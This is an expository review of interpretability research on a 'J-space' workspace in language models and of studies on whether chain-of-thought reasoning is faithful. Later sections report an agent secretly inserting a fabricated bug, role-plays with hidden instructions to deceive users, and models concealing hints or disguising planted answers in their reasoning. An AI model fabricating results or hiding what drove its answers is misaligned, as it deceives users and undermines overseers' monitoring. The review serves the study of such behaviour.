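| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If the model compared that sentence with the label "Spanish" in the J-space, changing the label to "French" should have hidden the mismatch, but the model still detected it.

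Across eight passages, the model's answers in the naming and inference tasks changed to match the swap in essentially every trial, while its continuations and its detection of the foreign sentence hardly changed. The name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in all the tasks. This is probably the clearest example of a concept being readable without affecting the answer.

The experiment supports only a fairly narrow conclusion, that continuation does not need the label "Spanish" at the edited positions. The researchers edited the activations on the question but not on the passage, so the model could have identified the language directly from the Spanish text, or detected the French sentence while reading it. They also swapped only the names of the languages. Continuing in Spanish requires Spanish words, many of which have their own J-lens vectors, so the experiment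 does not rule out that continuation uses the J-space in other ways.

### A character count that appears on request

In another experiment, the readout lacked the relevant information until a task called for it. The model was given a passage with line breaks at a regular width, and continuing it properly requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The model broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the top three words anywhere in the readout.

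When the researchers instead asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When they asked for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote a number. The researchers then swapped counts in the forties for the corresponding counts in the sixties at every position. The direct answer became "65", rather than the 66 an exact swap would give, and the letter became "S", but the line break did not move. Eleven passages showed the same pattern.

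The swap didn't move the line break, but this is weak evidence because the numbers were practically absent, so there was little to swap. The Spanish experiment avoids this problem because "Spanish" was clearly present when the researchers swapped it. For line breaks, the better evidence is that the model wrapped the text correctly without any readable count, so it must have represented the line length in some form that the J-lens doesn't detect.

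Whether the model loads other properties of a text into the J-space also depends on the question. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model identical passages after a question that asked for either the next word or a property such as part of speech, tense or dialect. When asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective where the sentence needed one and continued a British-spelled passage with "colour". But the names of these properties appeared in the J-space at few or no positions in the passage unless the question asked for them.

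Whether a task uses a J-lens vector can also depend on the layer. In one experiment, the model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implied France. One task was to name that country, and the other was to name a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers left the model able to name it in the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to say it in the second. Removing "France" from the late workspace layers made the model less likely to say it in either task. Results on the experiment's 63 items suggest that the early representation helps the model avoid saying a word, while the late one helps it say the word.

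### Removing the ten strongest directions

These experiments change one concept at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a broader test, in which they removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens in an unedited run, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from outputting its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the test covered different ranges of layers.

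On two-hop questions, where the unedited model was nearly always right, heavy ablation reduced accuracy to almost zero. On ordinary text, most next-word predictions changed much less. Where they did change, the model tended to lose something it had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Its continuations were still plausible but more generic.

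The researchers then tried fourteen tasks, with an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for comparison.

| Effect of ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even when heavy | Multiple-choice exam questions, odd-one-out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Score fell well below that of intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
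| Smaller with written steps than without | School mathematics problems, which count as two tasks |

This experiment removes only part of the J-space, although Anthropic's summary describes it as deleting the J-space entirely. Around 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, and the procedure removes at most ten of them. Neel Nanda notes in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that each concept is also only partly removed, because the J-lens vectors are imprecise. When the model can still do a task after the removal, it may be using what is left.

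Removing any ten directions might do some damage, so the drops in performance need to be compared with a control. The researchers ran a control with random directions over the medium range of layers for the two-hop questions and ordinary text, but they do not report it for the fourteen tasks. Ten random directions also usually contain much less of an activation than its ten most active J-lens directions, so removing them disturbs the model less unless the researchers match the sizes of the disturbances, which they don't describe doing here. They did match sizes in a separate ablation experiment on how the model describes experiences. In that experiment, J-space ablation made the model's language much more mechanical, while the controls left it nearly unchanged. This makes general damage a less likely explanation for the fourteen tasks, but does not rule it out.

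The kind of answer a task requires may also explain part of the pattern. In the tasks where performance held up, the model mostly picks from a few options or copies something from the prompt. In the tasks where performance dropped sharply, it has to produce an answer it isn't given, sometimes a long one.

### Why written steps help

The mathematics problems come from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the two versions differ because a model that writes out its steps no longer has to hold them in the J-space. To answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, for example, a model has to keep 21 and then 42 in its activations. If it writes "21", it can read that number back from the text, and the next step is only to double it.

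This is plausible, but the ablation's design also favours written steps. The ablation spares the model's most likely next tokens, which include "21" when the model is about to write it. When the model answers directly, it never gets to the point of writing "21", so the number isn't spared. Some of the difference could therefore come from this exemption. Repeating the comparison without the exemption would help test this, but it would also interfere with the model's ability to write the numbers at all.

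### Flexible and automatic processing

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results as a division between flexible and automatic processing. They propose that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the context requires, and bypasses it when a well-practised computation can run by itself. Naming an author who wrote in the passage's language would then be flexible, and continuing the passage would be automatic.

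The line-length experiment supports this account best, because the same information is involved each time and only its use changes. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) interpret the result as information moving from an automatic form to an accessible one on demand. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the comparison with the brain, discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress, so their support is informed but not entirely independent.

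As a general explanation, though, the distinction partly restates the results. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a computation as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space, but then "automatic computations bypass the J-space" would be true whatever the experiments found. They also acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space, and that they chose the language and line-length tasks because the distinction seemed clear in those cases.

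Several results don't fit the everyday meaning of "automatic" well. The swap didn't affect the model's ability to spot a foreign sentence on request, which seems fairly deliberate. Performance on trivia questions collapsed, even though the researchers list recalling a single fact among the automatic tasks. On the arithmetic problem above, the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, while the last one uses the readable value 42 as an input, so addition doesn't seem to be always flexible or always automatic.

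Nanda suggests a reason for the division that depends less on the comparison with people. If many parts of a model produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, a common direction means they don't each need a separate format. Information that only one part produces and only one part uses can stay in a private format. This would explain why a line count stays out of the J-space until someone asks about it. It also suggests a non-circular test, in which researchers could count how many parts of a model use a piece of information, predict whether the J-space mediates its effects, and then run the swap.

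### Tests on open models

There is less independent evidence that the model computes with these concepts than that the lens can read them. Nanda and two collaborators fitted a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts. Both the readouts and the swaps worked on multilingual questions, and the lens also found the intended words behind typing errors. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thinks this could be because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is less capable.

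In the two-hop experiments, which are the most relevant here, swapping the intermediate had a weak effect, and swapping the answer directly worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions were easy enough for Qwen to answer without a separate intermediate step. If so, the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it also doesn't confirm that the J-space mediates two-hop reasoning in Qwen. Nanda's list of repeated experiments doesn't include the split test, the language and line-length experiments, or the fourteen-task ablation.

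The LessWrong post *Models are blind outside the J-space NLAs aren't* describes an experiment on Llama-3.3-70B that comes closer to the split test. The author divided concept vectors into a J part and a remainder, added one part or the other to the model's activations at matched strength, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The J part here contained everything along the strongest few hundred or few thousand directions of the lens matrix, whereas Anthropic's was a combination of a few word vectors.

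With 200 directions, the J part accounted for 6.1% of the concept vectors' variance, which the author took as a match for Anthropic's 6–7%. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two methods define the part differently. In the first trial, with six concepts, the model seemed to detect the J part better than the remainder. With 16 concepts the result reversed, and the model named the concept about half the time from the remainder and never from the J part. The author then tried other cutoffs, and at 2,000 directions the model named the concept 80% of the time from the J part and never from the remainder.

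The author chose 2,000 because it gave the cleanest separation, so the 80% and 0% need confirmation on new concepts. The experiment still suggests that this model has no sharp natural boundary, at least with this way of dividing the activation. At 2,000 directions, the J part had only about 30% of the variance. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so 2,000 random directions would contain about 24% on average. Share of variance again seems to be a poor guide to what the model can report.

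Adding the remainder to neutral text also raised the log-probability of the concept's word by an average of at least 13.7. This multiplies the probability by about 900,000, although it may have started near zero. The model's answers never named the concept in those 32 trials. In Llama, content outside the author's J part can therefore strongly affect word probabilities, even when the model's answers deny that it noticed anything.

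Results from smaller models conflict. *Small models have a global workspace* reports positive results on open models including Qwen, while *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much older model. GPT-2 may be too weak at multi-step questions for a fair test of mediation, because researchers can't find where a model stores an intermediate step unless the model computes that step.

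## Whether the model has a global workspace

Global workspace theory is an account of how information becomes conscious in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, trace it to Bernard Baars. He proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors, for things like vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. In his theory, a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared store, the workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The workspace holds very little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it. In the version that Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed, entry is also sudden. About a quarter of a second after a person sees something, brain activity either dies away or spreads widely and sustains itself, which they call ignition.

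In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in Claude. They claim that the model can report the concepts in the J-space, bring concepts into it on request, reason with them, and use one concept for many purposes (as in the France-to-China swap). They also claim that the model can do routine work, such as continuing a Spanish passage, without using the J-space. They do not claim that the model shares the brain's architecture.

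### Access and felt experience

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "conscious". Access consciousness means that information is available for reasoning, controlling action and reporting. Phenomenal consciousness means felt experience. Gurnee and colleagues write only about access consciousness and take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

Experts disagree about how distinct access and felt experience are. Dehaene and Naccache expect the puzzle of felt experience to disappear once scientists can explain access in enough detail. Another invited commentary on the paper is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They think the results should modestly raise the probability that language models have felt experience, but remain very uncertain. One reason for their uncertainty is that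 scientists developed workspace theory mainly to explain why some human brain states are conscious and others are not. The theory may therefore omit conditions that all human brains meet and a language model doesn't, such as being made of living cells.

One of Anthropic's experiments probably doesn't bear on felt experience, though it seems to. While Claude narrated its stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58% of the sampled positions and layers, and "feeling" at 17%. But the ablation that made this narration more mechanical had the same effect when the model described someone else, such as a person opening a letter from a friend who had been silent for years. The J-space therefore seems to help the model write vividly about anyone's experience.

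### Reporting a concept

In the simplest report test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in a late readout at the colon before the answer, and the model gave that answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" J-lens vector with the "Rugby" one, it answered "Rugby".

They repeated this over fourteen categories, with replacements that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. Swapping the J-lens vectors put the replacement in the top five answers in 88% of trials, compared with 59% when swapping only the J-space part of a concept vector and 5% when swapping only the rest of it.

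The answer comes straight after the colon, so the swap may simply change a word that the model is about to write.

A test with injected thoughts partly addresses this problem. Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the paper, introduced the procedure in a 2025 study of introspection. The researchers tell the model that they may have implanted a thought in its activations, and ask what it detects. In the new version, they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations on the user's message. The model named lightning when it reached the point in its reply where it had to identify the thought, but not before. If the vector had simply pushed the model to say "lightning", the word would have appeared elsewhere in the reply too. In trials with 100 concepts, the model named the injected one more than half the time.

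The test shows less about whether the model can notice an intrusion. When the researchers injected no concept and started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely answer was "elephant". That word had already ranked high in the readout at a comma in the instructions, which gave the researchers the idea of injecting concepts there. The model seems to name whatever concept is present at those positions, whether or not anyone injected it.

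### Holding a concept in mind

To test whether the model could control its internal representations, the researchers had it copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They read the J-lens at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first at several layers, "lemon" was sometimes near the top, and words like "imagine" and "thinking" also appeared. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout at the same token changed across layers from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven". In both cases, the readout in the last layers switched to "edly", the next token of the sentence.

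The concept almost never appeared when the prompt did not mention it. When the model was told to ignore the concept, it still sometimes appeared, but much less often than when the model was told to concentrate on it. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of something think of it more than they otherwise would.

This is weaker evidence of control than it first appears, because mentioning the concept without any instruction also brought it into the J-space on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on the concept raised the rate only modestly, and telling it not to think about the concept produced about the same rate as just mentioning it. The arithmetic showed the same pattern, so the model may work out any sum it sees, even when not asked to. The best evidence for control is that describing the concept as irrelevant lowered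 the rate well below that of a bare mention in every model tested.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Anthropic's announcement tried something similar with an open Qwen model. On the first attempt, the model stopped copying at the word "wooden" and listed sea creatures. After the commenter told it to copy the sentence exactly, ocean-related words still appeared in the readout several tokens before "wooden". The test was informal, but it also suggests that the control is imprecise.

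### How much fits at once

About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, but several may represent the same idea. To count ideas, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a list word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in any workspace layer.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, however long the list had become, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The count can exceed the limit of 25 per layer because it combines about 14 layers. The model is presumably representing the category "animals", which the lens displays as many animal names. When the list moved on to colours, the animal names disappeared within a few words.

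These results bring the J-space closer in capacity to human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache had considered 25 concepts too many for a close match, and suspected that the lens was counting several facets of one idea separately. Butlin and colleagues point out that the count could also be too low, because the lens cannot name most concepts that lack a single-token word.

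There is also some evidence of competition. When the model held two concepts in mind while copying, they appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance would predict. A concept and a sum, however, tended to appear at different tokens. Where one was present, the other was present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. Adding the concept also reduced how often the answer to the sum reached the top five anywhere in the reply, from 95% to 72%.

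A small workspace limits a language model less than it limits a person, who has no complete record of the previous minute to consult. The model's attention heads can retrieve information from any earlier position, so a word that has dropped out of the J-space can return when the model needs it.

### The heads that carry J-space content

For the J-space to broadcast its contents, other parts of the model have to receive them. MLP blocks respond unusually strongly to J-lens vectors, which provides one route at each position. To look for a route between positions, Gurnee and colleagues examined the matrix that each attention head applies to the information it copies. They scored heads on two measures:

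- **Gain:** how much the head amplifies J-lens vectors compared with random directions.
- **Label preservation:** how reliably the vector for a word still resembles that word's vector, and not another's, after the head has copied it.

The researchers ranked the heads in the workspace layers on two measures, scored each head by the worse of its two rankings, and called the top 1% "broadcast heads". The best heads for J-lens vectors scored higher on both measures than the best heads for comparison sets, including a rotated copy of the same vectors. The researchers then compared the effect of switching off the broadcast heads with the effect of switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers.

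| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Next-token predictions that changed | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected thought (0.54 with all heads on) | 0.09 | No decrease |

The drop from 0.54 to 0.09 is the most striking of these results because the model's ordinary predictions hardly changed. The drop shows that these heads carry an injected concept from the user's message to the reply. Broadcasting requires this, but a private connection between two parts of the model could also carry the concept. Butlin and colleagues add that the scores are averages, so each head might carry only some J-space concepts, or carry them imperfectly. They would find the case more convincing if single heads carried most of the J-space accurately.

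### Sudden onset

The blended-country test that supports the boundary at layer 38 was designed to look for something like ignition. The researchers replaced the input vector for a country in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with

input = (1 − α)B + αA

where A and B are the input vectors for the two countries and α runs from 0 to 1. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting activation h had moved from the one for pure B towards the one for pure A:

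share = ((h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B)) / ((h_A − h_B) · (h_A − h_B))

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with α. From about layer 38 onward, it switched abruptly from near 0 to near 1 as α increased.

For the most ambiguous blend of each pair, the shares clustered around 0.5 in early layers. About halfway through the model, the J-space part of the activation had settled on one country in most trials, while the rest was often still between the two. In later layers, the rest had mostly settled too.

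This looks like the all-or-none behaviour that the theory predicts, and it begins at the same depth as readable J-lens content. But the abrupt switch also occurs outside the J-space, though the J-space settles somewhat sooner. The paper also cites Janiak and colleagues, who had earlier found that middle-layer activations stay fairly stable as an input changes, then jump. Abrupt switching may therefore be common in these networks, whether or not they have a workspace.

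The test also varied which country the input resembled, not how strong the input was. Experiments on human ignition often use stimuli so faint that people sometimes miss them. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing the same picture at different contrasts to a model that accepts images. If the comparison with human ignition holds, early layers should respond in proportion to the contrast, and the J-space should switch on at a threshold. They accept that the blended inputs produced a rapid, all-or-none transition, but still list ignition as something that "remains to be fully demonstrated".

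### Training the model on reflections it never has to write

If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when asked should change how it behaves when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training, on Haiku 4.5:

1. They took 10,000 task prompts from Anthropic's training environments, let the model work on each, and cut the transcript off at some point.
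2. They added a question asking the model to reflect, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection applying the relevant ones to the task.
4. They removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model to produce the reflection without them. Only the words of the reflection counted in training.

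The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. One benchmark had 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly added one to the code. The model had to summarise the agent's progress, and a grader scored the summary for dishonesty from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The other benchmark had 100 role-plays in which the model had hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to win more business. A score of 0 meant the model refused and told the user about the instructions, and 1 meant it followed them.

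After training, more words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared in the J-space before the model answered. To test whether these words mattered, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 176 of them on the first benchmark and 63 on the second.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Score with the directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabricated bug | Trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
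| Deceptive role-play | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deceptive role-play | Trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first benchmark, removing the directions undid 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement (83%) without affecting the original model. On the second, it undid 0.18 of the 0.33 improvement (55%), but it also made the original model more deceptive. With the directions removed from both models, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the original, about three quarters of the initial 0.33 gap. So the ethics words seem to account for most of the improvement on the first benchmark and perhaps only a quarter on the second.

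The training clearly changed the model's behaviour, but it is less clear that this supports the workspace account. Neel Nanda, in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, calls the experiment very cool but not much evidence for the paper's main claims, because various theories of language models could have motivated it. Researchers had already found that training on written reasoning can change how a model computes even when it no longer writes the reasoning. The main comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether 10,000 passages about honesty would have helped as much in another form.

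The ablation is better evidence for the account than the improvement is. But some of the ablation's effect could come from the model no longer writing certain words, as with other edits that affect long replies.

### Self-monitoring and missing recurrence

Dehaene and Naccache regard the paper as a landmark in consciousness research, and are particularly struck that the J-space emerged from training without anyone designing it. They think a conscious machine would have to both make selected information available throughout the system and monitor itself. In their view, the J-space meets the first requirement, but the evidence for the second is preliminary. Dehaene used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of their commentary.

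Some of that evidence comes from telling the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept nearly always appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93% of trials in the finished assistant, compared with 17% in the base model, and "damn" appeared on 82%, compared with 30%. Neither appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept. This could mean that the assistant notices its failure, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction alone might bring up these words. Comparing successful and failed attempts at suppression would help to separate the two explanations.

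The biggest architectural difference between Claude and the brain is that Claude lacks recurrence. In the brain, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and these loops keep information in the workspace. In a transformer, the type of network that Claude uses, a concept that forms at layer 60 can reach only later layers, at that position and the ones after it, so broadcasting is never fully global. The early layers can receive the concept only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back.

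Dehaene and Naccache give two reasons why the network's lack of loops may matter less than it seems. First, successive layers can carry out successive steps, and Gurnee and colleagues note that this lets a network without loops imitate one for as many steps as it has layers. Second, the model takes in each token it writes, which connects its current state to later ones. This loop carries much less information than the brain's, though, because a token contains far less information than an activation. Neither substitute gives the model spontaneous activity when nobody is running it. Dehaene and Naccache also point out that Claude has no body and keeps no lasting memory of a conversation, so it probably lacks any sense of a continuous self.

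They propose further tests from human research. One uses sequences whose last item depends on the first, because people seem to need conscious access to link items separated by a gap. Lindsey adapted this for Claude with lists in which, for example, "river" always comes last if "violin" comes first. In preliminary results, removing J-space content impaired the model's predictions when other words separated the two words, but not when they were adjacent. This kind of test is useful because the theory predicts which version should fail.

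### A set of concepts or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are privileged, meaning the model can report them and use them flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a "stream", a connected system with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that this stream is a workspace in the theory's full sense, linking specialised modules and broadcasting the same information to all of them.

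The researchers consider the evidence for the weakest claim strong. They find the capacity limits, the chains of reasoning and the broadcast heads suggestive of a stream, but not conclusive. For instance, concepts useful for arithmetic and concepts useful for creative writing might reach the rest of the model by unrelated mechanisms, and both would still appear in the J-lens if they made related words more likely. Nobody has yet explained how information enters the J-space. This is probably the most important gap, because shared control over entry is much of what would make the J-space a single system.

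No one has shown that Claude contains the modules that a global workspace is supposed to connect, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of them. The model may consist of many overlapping circuits of different sizes. In that case, "broadcast to every module" has no clear meaning, and the finding that J-lens vectors affect many circuits shows only a looser resemblance to a workspace.

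The lens may also produce some of the evidence itself. It selects directions for their effect on future output, so its success on the report tests is unsurprising. Butlin and colleagues extend this point to broadcasting, since such a method should be expected to find unusually influential directions even if each has its influence in a different way.

The concern is weaker for the two-hop swaps and the line-length experiment, because the lens's definition doesn't guarantee their results. It applies partly to the capacity results, because what the lens can name affects the count but doesn't explain why colours displace animals.

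The lens detects only words, so it would also miss any part of a workspace that the model can't easily put into words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an image-generating model might develop a visual part of its workspace, which would require a different tool to find.

On present evidence, Claude has a privileged set of concepts that it can report and reason with, and these may well form a connected system. "Global workspace" is a reasonable analogy for this, but researchers have not shown that Claude has the brain-like structure the full theory describes.

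### What others have reproduced

The most detailed independent replication is the one that Nanda carried out with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda reports reproducing the core claims, by which Nanda means that models have some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. The results of individual experiments were mixed. Besides the successes with multilingual questions and typing errors, the doubtful two-hop results, and the failures on rhyming and arithmetic, the group reported the following:

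| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model reports | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Similar, but less clean, with four or five bands instead of three |
| Associations | Low score, but relevant words ranked well above others |

The repeated experiments do not include those on injected thoughts, word lists, broadcast heads, blended countries or reflection training. Most of the evidence that distinguishes a workspace from a set of useful concepts therefore still comes only from Anthropic. Nanda takes no strong view on the comparison with the brain and is not convinced by all the details of the J-space's structure. Nanda also thinks some of the evidence may have other explanations or may not carry over to other models.

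Qwen's vocabulary includes tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"). Nanda's group also found that four of these tended to appear in the readout after ambiguous text, including puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. When the researchers steered the model away from them, it recognised puns and wordplay less often. After "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it praised the health benefits of eggs instead of mentioning the joke. If this holds up, the J-space can contain a record of what the model is trying to do, as well as the concepts it is working on. The evidence is preliminary, because the group chose prompts whose readouts contained these tokens, used only two prompts per category, and found that simply removing the tokens had little effect.

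Other public projects mostly test the lens itself. *JLence* rebuilt it from the published description for four Qwen and Gemma models, using one laptop-class Apple chip, and checked its derivatives against small numerical changes. The results agreed to within about 1–2%. *jspace lenses* provides fitted lenses for five open models and raw evaluation data. The company Apolo asked Qwen2.5 for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a lens showed "France" in the middle layers even when the question was in Russian. These projects show that outsiders can build the lens and find unstated concepts with it. Checking the workspace claim would take something more like the word lists or the broadcast-head test, which researchers could run on the same open models.

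## Whether an internal view shows the model's real reasoning

An auditor who reads a model's activations usually wants to know why the model gave its answer, which matters whether or not the J-space is a global workspace. Researchers have good evidence that a model's chain of thought often leaves out things that affected the answer. Tools like the J-lens may do better because they don't depend on what the model writes. But their output also describes the model in words, so they can fail in some of the same ways.

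### Faithful, plausible, accurate and honest explanations

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model used. More broadly, an explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. A plausible explanation only has to convince its reader, and even a careful reader often can't tell from the text alone whether it is also faithful.

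Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, planted wrong answers in the text around exam questions and tested the open model OLMo-3 at different stages of its training. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed the conflict, and wrote that it would go with the planted answer anyway. In one case it added that it was "not sure why". This reasoning seems faithful, even though the answer was wrong. After the next stage, the model followed the planted answers less often. When it did follow one, it was more likely to rework its derivation to reach that answer and present the result as its own, which made its reasoning more plausible but less faithful.

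Accuracy is also a poor guide to faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across its models and datasets. It found a clearer link with uncertainty, as the reasoning behind the final answer tended to be less faithful when the model spread its probability over several answers (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80).

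A model can give an unfaithful explanation without lying. The standard example comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway roughly estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and the model combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model had probably learned this description from people's explanations of addition, and may have had no access to its own method.

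In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to examine features from Anthropic's earlier work on addition. One feature responds to numbers ending in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are near 95. It promotes sums ending in 95, the only ending that fits both conditions well. Another feature responds when both numbers being added fall within certain ranges, and it promotes an approximate sum. These readings fit the account of two pathways. But the Haiku example counts against the model's own description only if the internal account is right, so it can't also be evidence that internal accounts are faithful.

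### Hints that change the answer

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) is probably the best-known test of written reasoning. Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without six kinds of hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. If a hint changes a model's answer, it is presumably one of the causes, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Claude's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the hint test and extends it to other models.

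Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong option, and models switched to it in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, found that the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found for it. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain much of the difference. A model's rate can therefore vary from one test to another.

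The result also depends on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Young used a second method that counted any reasoning containing certain phrases as an acknowledgment and sent the remaining cases to three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
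| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. A phrase like "the professor believes" was enough for the second method, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The models apparently mentioned the professor in nearly every case, but presented the opinion as a reason for the answer in only about half of them. A reader who saw the professor mentioned in the reasoning could still misjudge what decided the answer.

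A model can also mention a factor that made no difference. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes an attempt to make models acknowledge hints more often by steering their activations. Steering substantially raised the overall rate only in Gemma-3 12B. According to the paper, even this increase might not be an improvement in faithfulness, because the models may already have favoured the hinted option for other reasons. Steering could have led the model to mention an irrelevant hint, or to pay attention to one it would otherwise have ignored.

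A reader can usually learn even less from a model's final answer than from the reasoning before it. By a rough keyword count, the models in Young's study mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts and 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets the difference as suppression, though an answer may omit the hint simply because it is short.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found it on ordinary benchmark questions, even in models that write out extended reasoning, though less than in other models. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with different reasoning each time.

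All these tests compare one piece of output with another. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure the consistency of a model's output, not how the model works internally. The tests can show that an explanation left something out, as the hint tests do. But a model that mentions every planted hint could still give a misleading account of everything else.

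### When the answer requires written steps

Written reasoning should be more reliable when a model can't get the answer without it. Dhoot and colleagues tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with questions that each model could usually answer correctly. A simple hint stated a wrong answer, while a complex hint gave a calculation such as (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. Here X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is option C.

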